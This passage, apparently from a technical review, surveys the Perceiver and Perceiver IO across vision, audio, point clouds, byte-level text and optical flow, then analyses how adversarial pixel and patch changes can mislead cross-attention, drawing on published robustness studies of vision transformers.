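Nguyen and colleagues gave an ordinary ViT every pixel as a separate element, with position encodings that start out random. On CIFAR-100, which has 32 × 32 images in 100 classes, a small ViT's accuracy rose from 83.7% with 2 × 2 patches to 86.4% with single pixels. On ImageNet at low resolution, the gain was 0.4 to 1.3 points, depending on model size. The team concludes that a vision model does not need a built-in assumption that nearby pixels belong together.

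Yet shuffling the pixels inside a patch-based ViT, which removes the same assumption, does great harm. The team suspects that shuffling also makes the patches less similar in structure. A ViT applies the same weights to every patch, which works well only if the patches are similar. A pixel-level transformer still applies the same weights to every pixel, but a pixel's three colour values mean the same thing everywhere. The Perceiver also uses shared weights to compute all its keys and values from pixels. Both models therefore still make assumptions about images, though fewer than a CNN does.

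Wang and colleagues varied the patch size of DeiT-Base on 64 × 64 images from ImageNet. Accuracy rose steadily from 68.2% with 16 × 16 patches to 81.3% with 4,096 single-pixel patches. The 2021 transformer received the same number of pixels and scored 24 points lower, probably mostly because the two models differ in size and training. The Perceiver's 21-point lead over the 2021 transformer is therefore poor evidence that a latent array is better than self-attention between pixels.

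The latent array clearly makes large inputs computationally practical. Wang and colleagues stopped at 4,096 elements for the transformer because self-attention required too much computation. To read all 50,176 pixels of a full-sized image, they switched to Adventurer, a model based on Mamba, which passes information along a list using computation that grows only in proportion to the list's length. Adventurer reached 84.6% with single pixels and 82.6% with 16 × 16 patches. It is not a transformer, so the result does not show what attention would achieve on the same input.

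Nguyen and colleagues note that the Perceiver has not spread as widely as plain transformers. They also think that efficiency may stop being a serious obstacle, since newer implementations of self-attention handle sequences of up to a million elements. Their pixel-level ViT would be a useful comparison for the Perceiver in robustness research, because neither model uses patches but only the Perceiver has a latent bottleneck. Attacking both could separate the effect of the bottleneck from the effect of removing patches.

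### Sound and video

AudioSet has 1.7 million ten-second training clips labelled with 527 kinds of event, such as speech or a passing car. A clip can have several labels, so the usual metric is mean average precision (mAP). For each class, average precision measures how close to the top the true examples come when all clips are ranked by the model's score. mAP is the mean over all classes, and a perfect result is 100.

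For audio, Jaegle and colleagues used a smaller Perceiver, with two cross-attentions and eight latent layers after each. Its input was either the raw waveform, cut into short segments, or a spectrogram, which records how strong each range of pitches is at each moment. The model processed 1.28 seconds of sound at a time, and the team averaged its outputs over 16 overlapping pieces of each clip to get the final score.

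| Model | Video | Sound | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-14 | – | 43.1 | – |
| CNN-14, plainer training | – | 37.5 | – |
| Separate networks, late fusion | 25.7 | 38.4 | 46.2 |
| Perceiver, raw audio | 25.8 | 38.3 | 43.5 |
| Perceiver, spectrogram | 25.8 | 38.4 | 43.2 |
| Perceiver, spectrogram, further tuning | – | – | 44.2 |

CNN-14, a convolutional network for sound, needs extra data augmentation and more frequent examples of rare classes during training to reach its best score. Without these, it scored slightly below the Perceiver, which was also trained without them. The Perceiver did as well on the raw waveform as on the spectrogram, although a spectrogram is designed using a good deal of human knowledge about sound.

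The Perceiver compares less favourably with other systems when it receives sound and video together. It puts both streams in one list, which saves the designer from deciding how to combine them. The best system in the comparison instead processed each stream with its own network and merged the results at the end, which is known as late fusion. It scored almost the same as the Perceiver on each stream alone but 2.7 points higher on the two together, even against the higher-scoring version of the Perceiver from the first round of tests.

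This result depended on video dropout, which replaced an example's entire video stream with zeros 30% of the time during training. Video dropout raised the spectrogram model's score from 39.9 to 43.2 and the raw-audio model's from 39.7 to 43.5. Without it, the spectrogram model scored only 1.5 points more than with sound alone. The team suggests that the network otherwise overfits to the video, which supplies far more data than the sound but is less informative about the labels. All these scores come from clips with both streams intact, so they don't show how well the model performs when one is missing or altered.

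Perceiver IO scored slightly higher than the Perceiver in a later comparison, with 43.3 against 42.4 for raw audio and video, and 44.9 against 43.6 with spectrograms. The second gain is hard to interpret because that Perceiver IO had four times as many parameters as the Perceiver it was compared with. The first version of the Perceiver paper reported higher figures, but the team withdrew them after discovering that its evaluation code had swapped classes and examples.

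### Point clouds

ModelNet40 tests whether a network can recognise an object, such as a chair or an aeroplane, from about 2,000 points on its surface. It has 40 classes and only 9,843 training examples. The Perceiver classified 85.7% of the test objects correctly, compared with 91.9% for PointNet++, a network designed for point clouds. PointNet++ also used extra geometric features and more elaborate augmentation, so the gap of about six percentage points is not due to architecture alone.

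Jaegle and colleagues were more interested in how general models handle data with no grid, such as point clouds. To test image models on this data, they arranged the points randomly in a two-dimensional grid and encoded their true coordinates as Fourier features. ResNet-50 scored 66.3%, while the ViT scored 59.6% with 16 × 16 patches and 78.9% with 2 × 2 patches. The ViT did better when each patch combined fewer unrelated points, and a transformer that read each point separately scored 82.1%. For each type of model, the team reported the version that scored best on the test set, so all these figures are somewhat optimistic.

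### Text as raw bytes

Most language models read text as tokens, which are words and word fragments produced by a separate program called a tokenizer. A list of tokens is about four times shorter than a list of letters. The Perceiver IO paper uses GLUE, a set of tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, to compare this approach with reading bytes directly. Jaegle and colleagues compared Perceiver IO with BERT, a transformer also trained on text with hidden words, and matched the models roughly by computation.

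| Model | Input | Layers | Parameters | Operations | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 512 tokens | 12 | 110 million | 109 billion | 81.1 |
| BERT on bytes | 2,048 bytes | 6 | 20 million | 130 billion | 71.5 |
| Perceiver IO | 512 tokens | 26 | 223 million | 119 billion | 81.2 |
| Perceiver IO | 2,048 bytes | 26 | 201 million | 113 billion | 81.0 |
| Perceiver IO, larger | 2,048 bytes | 40 | 425 million | 241 billion | 81.8 |

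Perceiver IO did practically as well on bytes as BERT did on tokens. BERT scored about ten points lower on bytes, but the gap can't be attributed to bytes alone because that version of BERT was much smaller. Self-attention over 2,048 elements takes so much computation that the model could have only a fifth of BERT's usual parameters within the compute limit. Perceiver IO could run 26 layers with the same computation because those layers work on 256 latents. It also had almost twice as many parameters as BERT Base, since the models were matched on computation rather than parameter count.

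A single Perceiver IO can also learn all eight GLUE tasks at once, with a separate output query for each. It averaged 81.8, compared with 81.0 for models trained on one task each.

Five years later, most large language models still use tokens. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) describes byte-pair encoding, which builds tokens by merging frequent sequences of bytes, as the de facto standard. Byte models have improved, but mostly with designs other than the Perceiver. The Byte Latent Transformer (2024) groups bytes into patches of varying length, and its developers found that it could match token models at sizes of up to 8 billion parameters.

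*Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (Maliyawala and Lisal, 2026) compares two models of about 350 million parameters, trained on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order. One took tokens as input and the other took fixed patches of four bytes. On unseen text, the token model needed an average of 0.916 bits to encode each byte, while the byte model needed 0.963, about 5% more (fewer is better). The token model also recalled more facts, but the byte model was better at manipulating characters, scoring 53.7% against 40.0% after the same extra training. The study trained only one pair of models, each from a single random starting point, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

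Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Byte Language Models* that byte transformers predicted text better than token transformers with the same number of parameters, but worse when both used the same amount of training computation. A byte model processes about four times as many elements for the same text, so with equal parameters it uses much more computation. The byte models also had two training and design improvements that the token models lacked. On a test of word manipulation, models of about a billion parameters scored 99.6% with bytes and 76.4% with tokens.

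None of these recent studies tested a Perceiver. They concern models that predict the next piece of text, whereas Perceiver IO filled in hidden words and then classified sentences. The studies confirm the Perceiver's basic premise that a network can learn language without a tokenizer, but models now usually save computation by grouping neighbouring bytes, an inductive bias that the Perceiver avoids.

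### Optical flow and a computer game

Optical flow was perhaps the most surprising success. Networks for this task usually have special components that compare small regions of two frames and refine the estimated movement step by step. Perceiver IO has no such components, and its latents do not keep the two-dimensional layout of the frames.

Jaegle and colleagues trained Perceiver IO on 400,000 pairs of synthetic images to predict how each pixel moves from one image to the next. They measured error as the average distance, in pixels, between the predicted and true end of each movement. On the harder version of Sintel, a benchmark made from an animated film, Perceiver IO's error was 2.42, compared with 2.57 for RAFT, a leading specialised network trained on the same data. On KITTI, which consists of real driving scenes, RAFT did better, with an error of 4.23 against Perceiver IO's 4.98. Perceiver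 IO beat PWCNet, an older specialised network, on both benchmarks.

The result did not depend on giving the model a small neighbourhood around each pixel. When the model received single pixels, with the two frames entered separately and linked in the input only by position features, the error on Sintel rose only to 2.63. On KITTI it rose to 5.93, slightly worse than PWCNet's 5.76.

The model did not learn on the standard training schedule until the team added an opening phase without augmentation. It usually worked well when they tried it on about ten real videos, but it tended to treat shadows as objects and sometimes predicted movement where there was none in smooth areas with compression artifacts. The synthetic training images contained neither shadows nor compression artifacts.

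In a last test, the team replaced a transformer in AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, with a small Perceiver IO that had 32 latents. The transformer had processed a list of up to 512 units and other objects in the game. AlphaStar still won 87% of its games against a built-in opponent, and the Perceiver IO needed 0.93 billion operations, compared with 3.3 billion for the transformer. The team did no tuning apart from trying two sizes for the latent array.

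### What generality costs

A network with few built-in assumptions has more ways to fit its training data, including ways that do not carry over to new images. On ImageNet, a Perceiver with separate weights for every layer classified 87.7% of training images correctly but only 72.9% of held-out ones. Sharing weights between rounds lowered training accuracy to 79.5% and raised held-out accuracy to 78.0%. Jaegle and colleagues say they made many of their design decisions to limit overfitting.

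Heavy augmentation serves the same purpose. The Perceiver was trained on images with random changes to colour, contrast and geometry. Perceiver IO also blended pairs of training images or pasted part of one into another, though this helped only slightly. With 300 million images for pretraining, Jaegle and colleagues could drop all augmentation except cropping, resizing and mirroring. They also gave each latent layer its own weights, and still obtained much higher accuracy. More data can evidently replace some of the knowledge built into a CNN, as it did for the ViT.

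The model also depends on good position features. When learned positions replaced Fourier features, ImageNet accuracy fell from 79.0% to 72.7% for Perceiver IO and from 78.6% to 67.6% for the original Perceiver. Pretraining the model to predict hidden pixels, as in the Hierarchical Perceiver, can make up for this loss.

A Perceiver needs more augmentation, weight sharing and pretraining than a CNN to reach the same accuracy, so equally accurate models of the two kinds will rarely have been trained the same way. This matters when comparing their robustness, because each of these techniques may affect how easily an attacker can fool a model.

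### How much detail the latents keep

The number of latents also limits performance. In the GLUE tests with bytes, Jaegle and colleagues varied the number of latents and adjusted their width to keep the computation about the same. The average score was 80.9 with 512 latents and 81.0 with 256, but it fell to 75.8 with 128, where the extra width did not make up for having fewer latents.

A test on video clips shows the loss of detail more directly. Perceiver IO had to reconstruct each clip's picture, sound and class label from its latents. With 784 latents, the latent array was 88 times smaller than the data. Cutting it to 196 latents made it 352 times smaller, which barely affected the picture but made the squared error of the sound about 19 times as large. Most of that increase came between 392 and 196 latents.

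The information the latents keep also depends on the training objective. In the version tuned for good reconstruction, the model identified the correct one of 700 classes for only about 10% of clips when the label was hidden. Giving the label more weight in training raised this to 45% but made the reconstructed video worse. The bottleneck therefore does not filter out a fixed type of information, such as fine detail or noise.

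*TimePerceiver* (2025), which forecasts time series such as electricity readings, showed the same limit. Like Perceiver IO, it combines a latent array with output queries. Its forecasts were worse when they relied on the latents alone, because the latents had lost detailed patterns in the signal, so its output queries read from the input elements instead.

### Present uses in science

Some scientific models now use Perceiver layers to combine measurements that differ in number or kind. Aurora, a weather forecasting model, receives maps of the atmosphere at many pressure levels, which correspond to different heights. *Finetuning a Weather Foundation Model with Lightweight Decoders for Unseen Physical Processes* (2025) explains that Aurora's encoder ends with a Perceiver that reduces these to three latent levels. A separate network then computes the forecast, and a second Perceiver expands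 the result to the original number of levels.

*BioAnalyst* (2025), a model for data on biodiversity, stays closer to the original design and reads all its input elements into one latent array.

In *Deep operator learning for efficient sampling from invariant measures* (2026), the input is a set of sensor points that describe a randomly evolving system, and the goal is to draw samples from the system's long-run behaviour. The encoder compresses all the points into a few latents and attends to the points again in every block, much like the original Perceiver. The task requires that the order of the points not affect the result. The encoder's attention meets this requirement because each attention result is a ratio of two sums over the points, which depends on their distribution and not on their order.

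In Aurora, the Perceiver receives features that earlier layers computed, not raw measurements. An attack on such a model would have to pass through those layers, so we could infer little from its success or failure about a Perceiver that reads pixels directly.

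## How can a changed input mislead cross-attention?

A changed pixel can mislead a latent by altering the value the latent reads from that pixel, or by altering how the latent divides its attention among all the pixels. Attackers have used both methods against vision transformers. The only evidence for the Perceiver is its formulas, which show how a change reaches the latents but not how much it harms a trained model.

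### Two routes from a pixel to a latent

Take one latent and one attention head in the Perceiver's first cross-attention. The latent has a query q. The i-th pixel has an input vector xᵢ, a key kᵢ = W_K xᵢ and a value vᵢ = W_V xᵢ, where W_K and W_V are learned matrices. (Real models also rescale each vector first, which this calculation ignores.) With d for the length of the query vector, the pixel's score sᵢ, its attention weight aᵢ and the head's output o are

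sᵢ = qᵀkᵢ / √d

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

o = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ

A small change to xᵢ affects o through the value vᵢ and through the score sᵢ. The value enters o with weight aᵢ, so it contributes aᵢW_V. The score affects every weight at once, because the weights must still sum to one. When sᵢ rises slightly, aᵢ grows at the rate aᵢ(1 − aᵢ) and every other weight aⱼ shrinks at the rate aᵢaⱼ. Multiplying these rates by the values and adding them up gives aᵢ(vᵢ − o). The score in turn depends on xᵢ through (W_Kᵀq)ᵀ/√d. The total effect is therefore

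∂o/∂xᵢ = aᵢ [ W_V + (vᵢ − o)(W_Kᵀq)ᵀ / √d ]

The W_V term is the value route, which changes what the latent receives from the pixel. The other term is the weight route, which changes how much weight the latent gives it. The weight route has an effect only if the pixel's value differs from the current average o, since moving attention to a pixel whose value equals o leaves o unchanged.

The factor aᵢ multiplies both terms, so when aᵢ is near zero, a small change to pixel i has almost no effect. A large change, however, can raise aᵢ from near zero to near one, which can't be seen from the derivative at the starting point.

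Two features of the Perceiver limit the attacker. Someone who alters a photograph controls only the three colour values among each pixel's 261 numbers, because the other 258 encode its position. The query in the first cross-attention is also the same for every image, so the attacker cannot change it, although a white-box attacker can compute it in advance. But later cross-attentions take their queries from the updated latents, so a change to the image that alters the latents in the first cross-attention can also change where the next one attends. The formula does not include this effect.

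### A small change to every pixel

One might expect a latent that averages 50,176 pixels to dilute any small change. A simple illustration shows that it does not. Suppose that all the scores start equal, so each pixel has a weight of 1/50,176, and that the attacker can shift one component of each pixel's value by 0.01. Shifting a single pixel moves the output by about 0.0000002. Shifting all of them in the same direction moves it by

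50,176 × 0.01 / 50,176 = 0.01

The number of pixels cancels out because the weights sum to one, so the result would be the same for 196 patches or for unequal weights. Averaging does reduce random noise, because random shifts mostly cancel each other.

Changing the attention weights works similarly. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the attacker has to raise some scores and lower others. Suppose one component of the value is +1 for half the pixels and −1 for the rest, so that equal attention weights give an average of 0. Raising the scores of the first half by 0.1 and lowering the others by 0.1 moves the average to about 0.1, however many pixels there are. These examples illustrate a single head and are not measurements. In a real model, the trained parameters determine how far a given change of colour shifts a value or a score.

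A more general result links vulnerability to input size. An attacker who can change each input value by up to a small ε can raise the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for common architectures at initialisation, this sum grows with the square root of the number of input values D, almost regardless of the architecture. This is roughly because standard starting weights make each entry of the gradient about 1/√D in size, and D such entries add up to √D. Doubling the height and width of an image quadruples D and so doubles the sum.

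If this held for the Perceiver, reading single pixels would not make it more vulnerable than reading patches. D is the number of colour values rather than the number of input elements, so it is 150,528 for a 224 × 224 image in both cases.

The proof assumes an untrained network and a loss that is linear near the image, and these assumptions may not hold here. In the paper's experiments, gradient size and vulnerability did track each other closely. But the experiments also suggest that a form of training with PGD can stop vulnerability from growing with input size.

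The paper also predates the ViT, and its argument does not obviously apply to softmax attention. When n pixels share attention equally, each pixel's gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, so the sum over all pixels does not grow. But averaging also shrinks the ordinary differences between images. If pixels varied independently, the average would differ from one image to the next by only about 1/√n as much as a single pixel does. The effect of a coordinated attack therefore still grows by a factor of √n relative to those differences, and later layers that rescale the latents could bring the growth back. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so the real factor would be smaller.

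### A large change in one place

An attacker who may change only a small area has more to gain from changing the attention weights. Suppose again that all scores start equal, and that the attacker wants one of n elements to take half of a latent's attention. Raising that element's score by s gives it a weight of eˢ/(eˢ + n − 1), which equals one half when s = ln(n − 1). If the attacker instead raises the scores of k elements by s each, they together take half of the attention when s = ln((n − k)/k).

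| Attacked area | Attacked elements | Other elements | Rise in score needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, Perceiver | 1 | 50,175 | 10.8 |
| One 16 × 16 patch, ViT | 1 | 195 | 5.3 |
| The same 16 × 16 area, Perceiver | 256 | 49,920 | 5.3 |
| 1% of the image, Perceiver | 502 | 49,674 | 4.6 |
| 1% of the image, ViT | 2 | 194 | 4.6 |

A single pixel needs a much larger rise than a single patch, but it also covers much less of the image. For equal areas, the required rise is the same in both models, so dividing the image into pixels does not by itself protect the Perceiver.

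An attacker has less control over each score in a Perceiver than in a ViT. All 768 colour values of a ViT patch feed into one key, whereas in a Perceiver the attacker has to raise the score of each of the 256 pixels in the same area with only three colour values. This could make a Perceiver's attention harder to capture, but it also makes the search easy. In the simplified formula, the score is linear in the three colour values, so the best colour for capturing one latent is always one of eight extremes, such as pure red or white.

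Equal starting scores are a simplification. If a pixel has 10% of a latent's attention, its score must rise by 2.2 for it to reach half, while a pixel with a millionth of the attention needs a rise of 13.8. The trained Perceiver's attention weights are very sparse, so some pixels would be far easier targets than the table suggests. An attacker would also have to redirect the attention of enough of the 512 latents to change the final label.

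### Attacks that redirect attention

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) attacked the weight route directly in vision transformers. In *Give Me Your Attention*, they first examined why ordinary attacks make little use of it. They split the gradient of self-attention into a value term and a weight term, much like the two terms above, and measured both in trained models. In most layers the weight term was typically about 20 times smaller. PGD uses only the sign of the total gradient, so the larger value term usually decides the direction of each step. An ordinary attack may therefore fail to find a way to capture attention even if one exists.

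They then tested how easily one element can capture attention, using random vectors in place of an image. The attacker could change one vector and had to make at least 95% of the queries give its key at least 99% of their attention. This took a smaller change when the weight matrices were larger, when the vectors were longer and when their average was further from zero. A non-zero average separates the queries and keys into two distant clusters, so a key that moves towards the queries gets closer to all of them at once. When queries and keys are mixed together, moving towards some queries means moving away from others.

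Trained models seem to meet these conditions. The size of the weights can be measured by the most that the combined query and key matrices can stretch a vector. In the first layer, this factor was 0.8 before training, 61 in a trained ViT-B and 175 in its differently trained counterpart, DeiT-B. In the Perceiver's first cross-attention, the effect would depend on the positions of the 512 learned queries relative to one another and to the keys. One change of colour could attract many latents if the queries form a tight cluster far from the keys, but if the queries are spread out, the attacker would have to choose which latents to attract.

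The resulting attack, Attention-Fool, adds a term to the usual loss that rewards high scores between the queries and the key of the attacked patch. The term uses scores before the softmax, where the gradients do not vanish. Because the weakest head or layer is not known in advance, the term covers all of them but gives most weight to those with the highest scores. The attack also rescales the queries and keys of each head to a common average length. Without this rescaling, it was much weaker than an attack with no attention term.

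Lovisotto and colleagues placed an unrestricted 16 × 16 adversarial patch in the top left corner of each of 1,000 ImageNet images, where it covered exactly one of the ViT's patches. This is 0.5% of a 224 × 224 image and 0.17% of a 384 × 384 one. They ran 250 steps of PGD with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack.

| Model | Unaltered images | Ordinary loss | With attention term for the class element |
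|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 49.0% | – |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, 384 × 384 | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, 384 × 384 | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

The attention term strengthened the attack on every transformer in the table, but the ordinary loss alone accounted for most of the effect. The results therefore show that these transformers are very vulnerable to patches, but give weaker evidence that captured attention is the reason. The comparison with ResNet-50 also depends on where the patch lies. A patch in the centre of the image lowered ResNet-50's accuracy to 31.1%, while most of the transformers did about as well as they had with the patch in its earlier position. With the central patch, DeiT-B at the higher resolution classified 42.3% of the images correctly, more than ResNet-50, but the patch covered a smaller share of its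 input.

Attention-Fool had a larger effect on DETR, a network that finds objects in an image by combining a CNN with a transformer. The attack was designed to make DETR miss objects. In the version with a 101-layer ResNet, a 64 × 64 patch covering less than 0.64% of the image lowered mean average precision from 54.4 to 31.8 with the ordinary loss and to 2.1 with the attention term added. The attention term alone was just as effective. Redirecting attention was evidently enough to make DETR miss most objects, including those far from the patch. The attack targeted self-attention in the first encoder layer, not the cross-attention in DETR's decoder. Lovisotto and colleagues consider it straightforward to extend the method to cross-attention, and that extension would be a natural first test for a Perceiver.

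### When the ranking reverses

*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar attack that also selects which part of the image to change. It adds up the attention that each patch receives from all the others in the fifth layer, then changes the pixels of the patch with the highest total by any amount. CNNs have no attention scores, so for them the team chose the area where the loss was most sensitive to the pixels.

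With one of the 196 patches altered, DeiT-S, a smaller DeiT, classified 6.25% of 2,500 ImageNet images correctly, compared with 24.00% for ResNet-50. With two patches altered, accuracy fell to 0.20% and 6.65%. The larger DeiT-B and ResNet-152 had similar accuracy with one altered patch, 22.12% and 22.64%, but DeiT-B was less accurate with two. These attacks used only the ordinary loss. Adding a reward for attention lowered DeiT-B's accuracy further, to 18.95%. Unlike Attention-Fool, this reward uses the attention weights after the softmax. When Lovisotto and colleagues tried it in their own attack, with a fixed patch position and a different optimiser, it was a weaker attack on ViT-B than the ordinary loss alone.

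Fu and colleagues also limited how many pixels the attacker could change. In the table, 0.05% of the image is about 25 pixels and 0.5% is about 250, nearly a whole patch.

| Share of pixels changed | Where | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | One patch | 68.99% | 57.01% |
| 0.5% | One patch | 7.89% | 24.00% |
| 0.5% | Anywhere in the image | 3.57% | 0.16% |

DeiT-S was stronger than ResNet-50 when 0.05% of the pixels were changed, however they were spread. When 0.5% were changed, DeiT-S was weaker if the pixels lay in one to eight patches, but stronger if they lay in 16 or more. ResNet-50 failed almost completely when the attacker could scatter that 0.5% across the whole image. DeiT-S was also stronger when the size of each change was tightly limited. With one patch altered by at most 8/255 per colour value, DeiT-S scored 66.83% and ResNet-50 scored 51.16%, but with a limit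 of 128/255, DeiT-S scored 14.50% and ResNet-50 scored 24.64%.

This pattern fits the two routes. Fu and colleagues plotted the attention of DeiT-S under a whole-image PGD attack with a budget below 1/255 and found that it hardly changed, so the damage must have come mainly through the values. Patch-Fool, which attacks a single patch, changed the attention maps substantially. The same two models can therefore rank differently in robustness under the two kinds of attack, and Fu and colleagues did find DeiT more robust than comparable ResNets under small whole-image changes.

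Adversarial training on small whole-image changes also helped against patches, but not enough. Training with a perturbation budget of 4/255 raised the smallest DeiT's accuracy under a one-patch attack from 4.01% to 22.48%, and ResNet-18's from 12.66% to 23.48%. With two patches, accuracy was 6.25% for the DeiT and 11.58% for the ResNet.

### Corrupted patches and adversarial patches

Published DeiT and ResNet models differ in training as well as architecture. To remove the difference in training, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, trained both types with the same method and paired models of similar size and accuracy. They took images that both models in a pair classified correctly, then either added common corruptions to randomly chosen patches at the highest severity or optimised the patches to cause a mistake. The table shows the fooling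 rate, the share of these images that the model then got wrong.

| Altered patches (of 196) | Treatment | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Corruption | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| 96 | Corruption | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| 196 | Corruption | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| 1 | Adversarial | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 2 | Adversarial | 59.3% | 95.4% |
| 4 | Adversarial | 87.2% | 100% |

DeiT-S resisted corruption better than ResNet-50 but was about twice as easy to fool with one adversarial patch. The smaller pair of models showed the same pattern. Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention. In their visualisations, DeiT gives little attention to corrupted patches, but an adversarial patch draws attention to itself and away from the object.

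They also found that the effect depends on the grid of patches. An adversarial patch that exactly covered one of DeiT-S's own patches fooled it 61.5% of the time, but this fell to 47.9% when the position was random and the patch could overlap several. If the attacker optimised the patch in one place and moved it by a single pixel, it almost never worked. It worked more often when moved by a full 16 pixels, which lined it up with the grid again. A Perceiver that reads single pixels has no such grid, so an attacker would not have this advantage.

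### Is attention the cause?

Gu and colleagues tested their explanation on other architectures. MLP-Mixer divides images into patches like a ViT but has no attention, and an adversarial patch fooled it 31.4% of the time, close to the rate for ResNet-50. Swin, a transformer whose patches attend only within a local window, was about as robust as the CNNs. Both results suggest that the weakness comes from global attention rather than from dividing images into patches. The Perceiver has global attention and no patches, so it would share the weakness if this explanation is right.

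But the models differ in other respects, and some results conflict. When a single patch was altered by at most 8/255, Fu and colleagues found the smallest DeiT more robust than ResNet-18, with 57.57% accuracy versus 45.31%. Gu and colleagues found the opposite with the same two architectures and about the same limit, reporting fooling rates of 11.2% for the DeiT and 2.9% for the ResNet. Fu and colleagues used published models, while Gu and colleagues trained their own with matched methods, which may explain the disagreement.

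Design choices other than attention can have large effects on robustness. When Gu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with weight standardisation, a technique that rescales the filters, a patch attack fooled it 51.3% of the time. Adding group normalisation, which rescales the network's internal signals, raised this to 71.1%, while accuracy on unaltered images barely changed. Neither version used attention, so a similar gap between a Perceiver and a CNN would not by itself show that cross-attention was the cause.

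### Changing the attention formula

To make attention harder to capture, Gu and colleagues divided all scores by a constant T greater than 1 before the softmax, which spreads attention more evenly. In the earlier illustration, this multiplies the required rise in score by T, so with T = 2 one patch among 196 would need a rise of 10.5 instead of 5.3. The change made DeiT more robust to adversarial patches and rarely lowered accuracy on unaltered images. It made little difference to Swin, as one would expect if Swin's local windows already prevent a single patch from dominating.

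Differential attention takes another approach. It computes two sets of attention weights, A₁ and A₂, and uses A₁ − λA₂, so that attention common to both largely cancels. The aim is to remove attention to irrelevant parts of the input, which sounds as if it should also help against attacks. Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, showed that it can do the reverse. If θ is the angle between the gradients of the two sets of weights, then

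‖∇(A₁ − λA₂)‖² = ‖∇A₁‖² + λ²‖∇A₂‖² − 2λ‖∇A₁‖‖∇A₂‖ cos θ

Suppose both gradients have the same length and λ is 0.8, the usual starting value. Subtraction then reduces the sensitivity to 0.2 times the original if the gradients point the same way, but raises it to 1.8 times the original if they point in opposite directions. Takahashi and colleagues argue that training encourages opposite directions, because A₁ has to rise where A₂ falls, and they often found opposing gradients in trained models.

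Subtraction also changes the value route. The combined weights sum to 1 − λ, or 0.2, so an equal shift in every value moves the output by only a fifth of that shift. But some combined weights can be negative, and an attacker can shift the values of those elements in the opposite direction to the rest so that all the contributions add up. The output can then move by as much as 1.8 times the shift if the two sets of weights do not overlap. A white-box attacker has no reason to produce the disturbances that subtraction suppresses, which are those that affect everything equally.

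In single-layer models trained on CIFAR images, differential attention was easier to attack than standard attention, with both whole-image changes and patches. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1/255, attacks succeeded 85% of the time when λ started at 0.8 and 41% when it started at 0.5. Accuracy on unaltered images was almost the same, at 87.0% and 86.1%.

Against small input changes (1/255), deeper differential models became harder to fool than standard ViTs, but at 4/255 attacks on both often succeeded. Takahashi and colleagues' explanation is that each layer cancels some of the disturbance left by the one before. Their theory is weaker evidence than the experiment because it compares upper limits on sensitivity, which need not reflect the actual values. If the average sensitivity per layer stays constant, the model with the lower limit also has the lower limit at every depth, so the formulas do not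 by themselves predict a reversal with depth. Depth did not always help. On Tiny ImageNet, attacks at 1/255 still succeeded more often against a four-layer differential model (28.2%) than against a standard one (23.1%).

*QUEST* (Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues, 2026) instead rescales every key to length 1. A standard attention score is the product of the query's length, the key's length and the cosine of the angle between them, so a very long key can attract attention from many queries that point in roughly the same direction. QUEST leaves the queries unchanged, so a query's length still determines how narrowly its attention is concentrated. The method was designed mainly to stabilize training and to keep a model from relying on a few conspicuous elements.

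With QUEST, no score can exceed the length of the query. The learned queries in a Perceiver's first cross-attention are fixed after training, so each latent would have a known maximum score for any image. This maximum would protect a latent only if training kept its query short. In the illustration with 50,176 pixels, if all scores start at zero, one pixel can take half the attention once the query's length reaches 10.8. QUEST also limits a key's length but not its direction, so an attacker could still turn a key towards a cluster of queries.

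The measured gains were small. The team trained two versions of ViT-Tiny, a small ViT, on ImageNet and attacked the whole image.

| Attention | Unaltered images | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.50% | 43.65% | 26.57% |
| QUEST | 73.33% | 45.26% | 27.29% |

Under AutoAttack, QUEST gained 0.72 percentage points, slightly less than its gain on unaltered images. Patches would be a more direct test, since they rely most on capturing attention. Govindarajan and colleagues also showed that QUEST works in CrossViT, a transformer with cross-attention, so trying it in a Perceiver should not require a new design.

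## Are transformers harder to fool than convolutional networks after ordinary training?

Several studies from 2021 found that after ordinary training, which uses no adversarial inputs, ViTs withstood very small changes to an image better than CNNs did. With the larger changes that robustness tests normally use, white-box attacks fool both kinds of network on almost every image. The models also differed in training data and method, so it is hard to tell how much of the ViTs' advantage comes from their architecture.

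Comparing ViTs with CNNs gives indirect evidence about the Perceiver. A ViT makes fewer assumptions about images than a CNN but more than a Perceiver, because it still cuts the image into patches. If dropping convolution makes a network harder to fool, a Perceiver might benefit too. But the Perceiver also has a latent bottleneck, which ViTs and CNNs lack, so the result might not carry over.

### A clear gap at very small budgets

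Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, attacked about 20 published ImageNet models, using 1,000 test images for each. The table gives the accuracy of some of these models under AutoAttack. The smallest budget, 0.26/255, is about a quarter of one colour level in an ordinary image file. Every model listed had 0.0% accuracy at 2.6/255, the largest budget they tried with this attack.

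| Model | Unaltered | 0.26/255 | 0.77/255 | 1.3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 77.6% | 48.1% | 6.0% | 0.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 39.8% | 5.4% | 0.6% |
| ViT-B/16 on ResNet features | 84.0% | 27.7% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Swin-S (attention within windows) | 81.8% | 7.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
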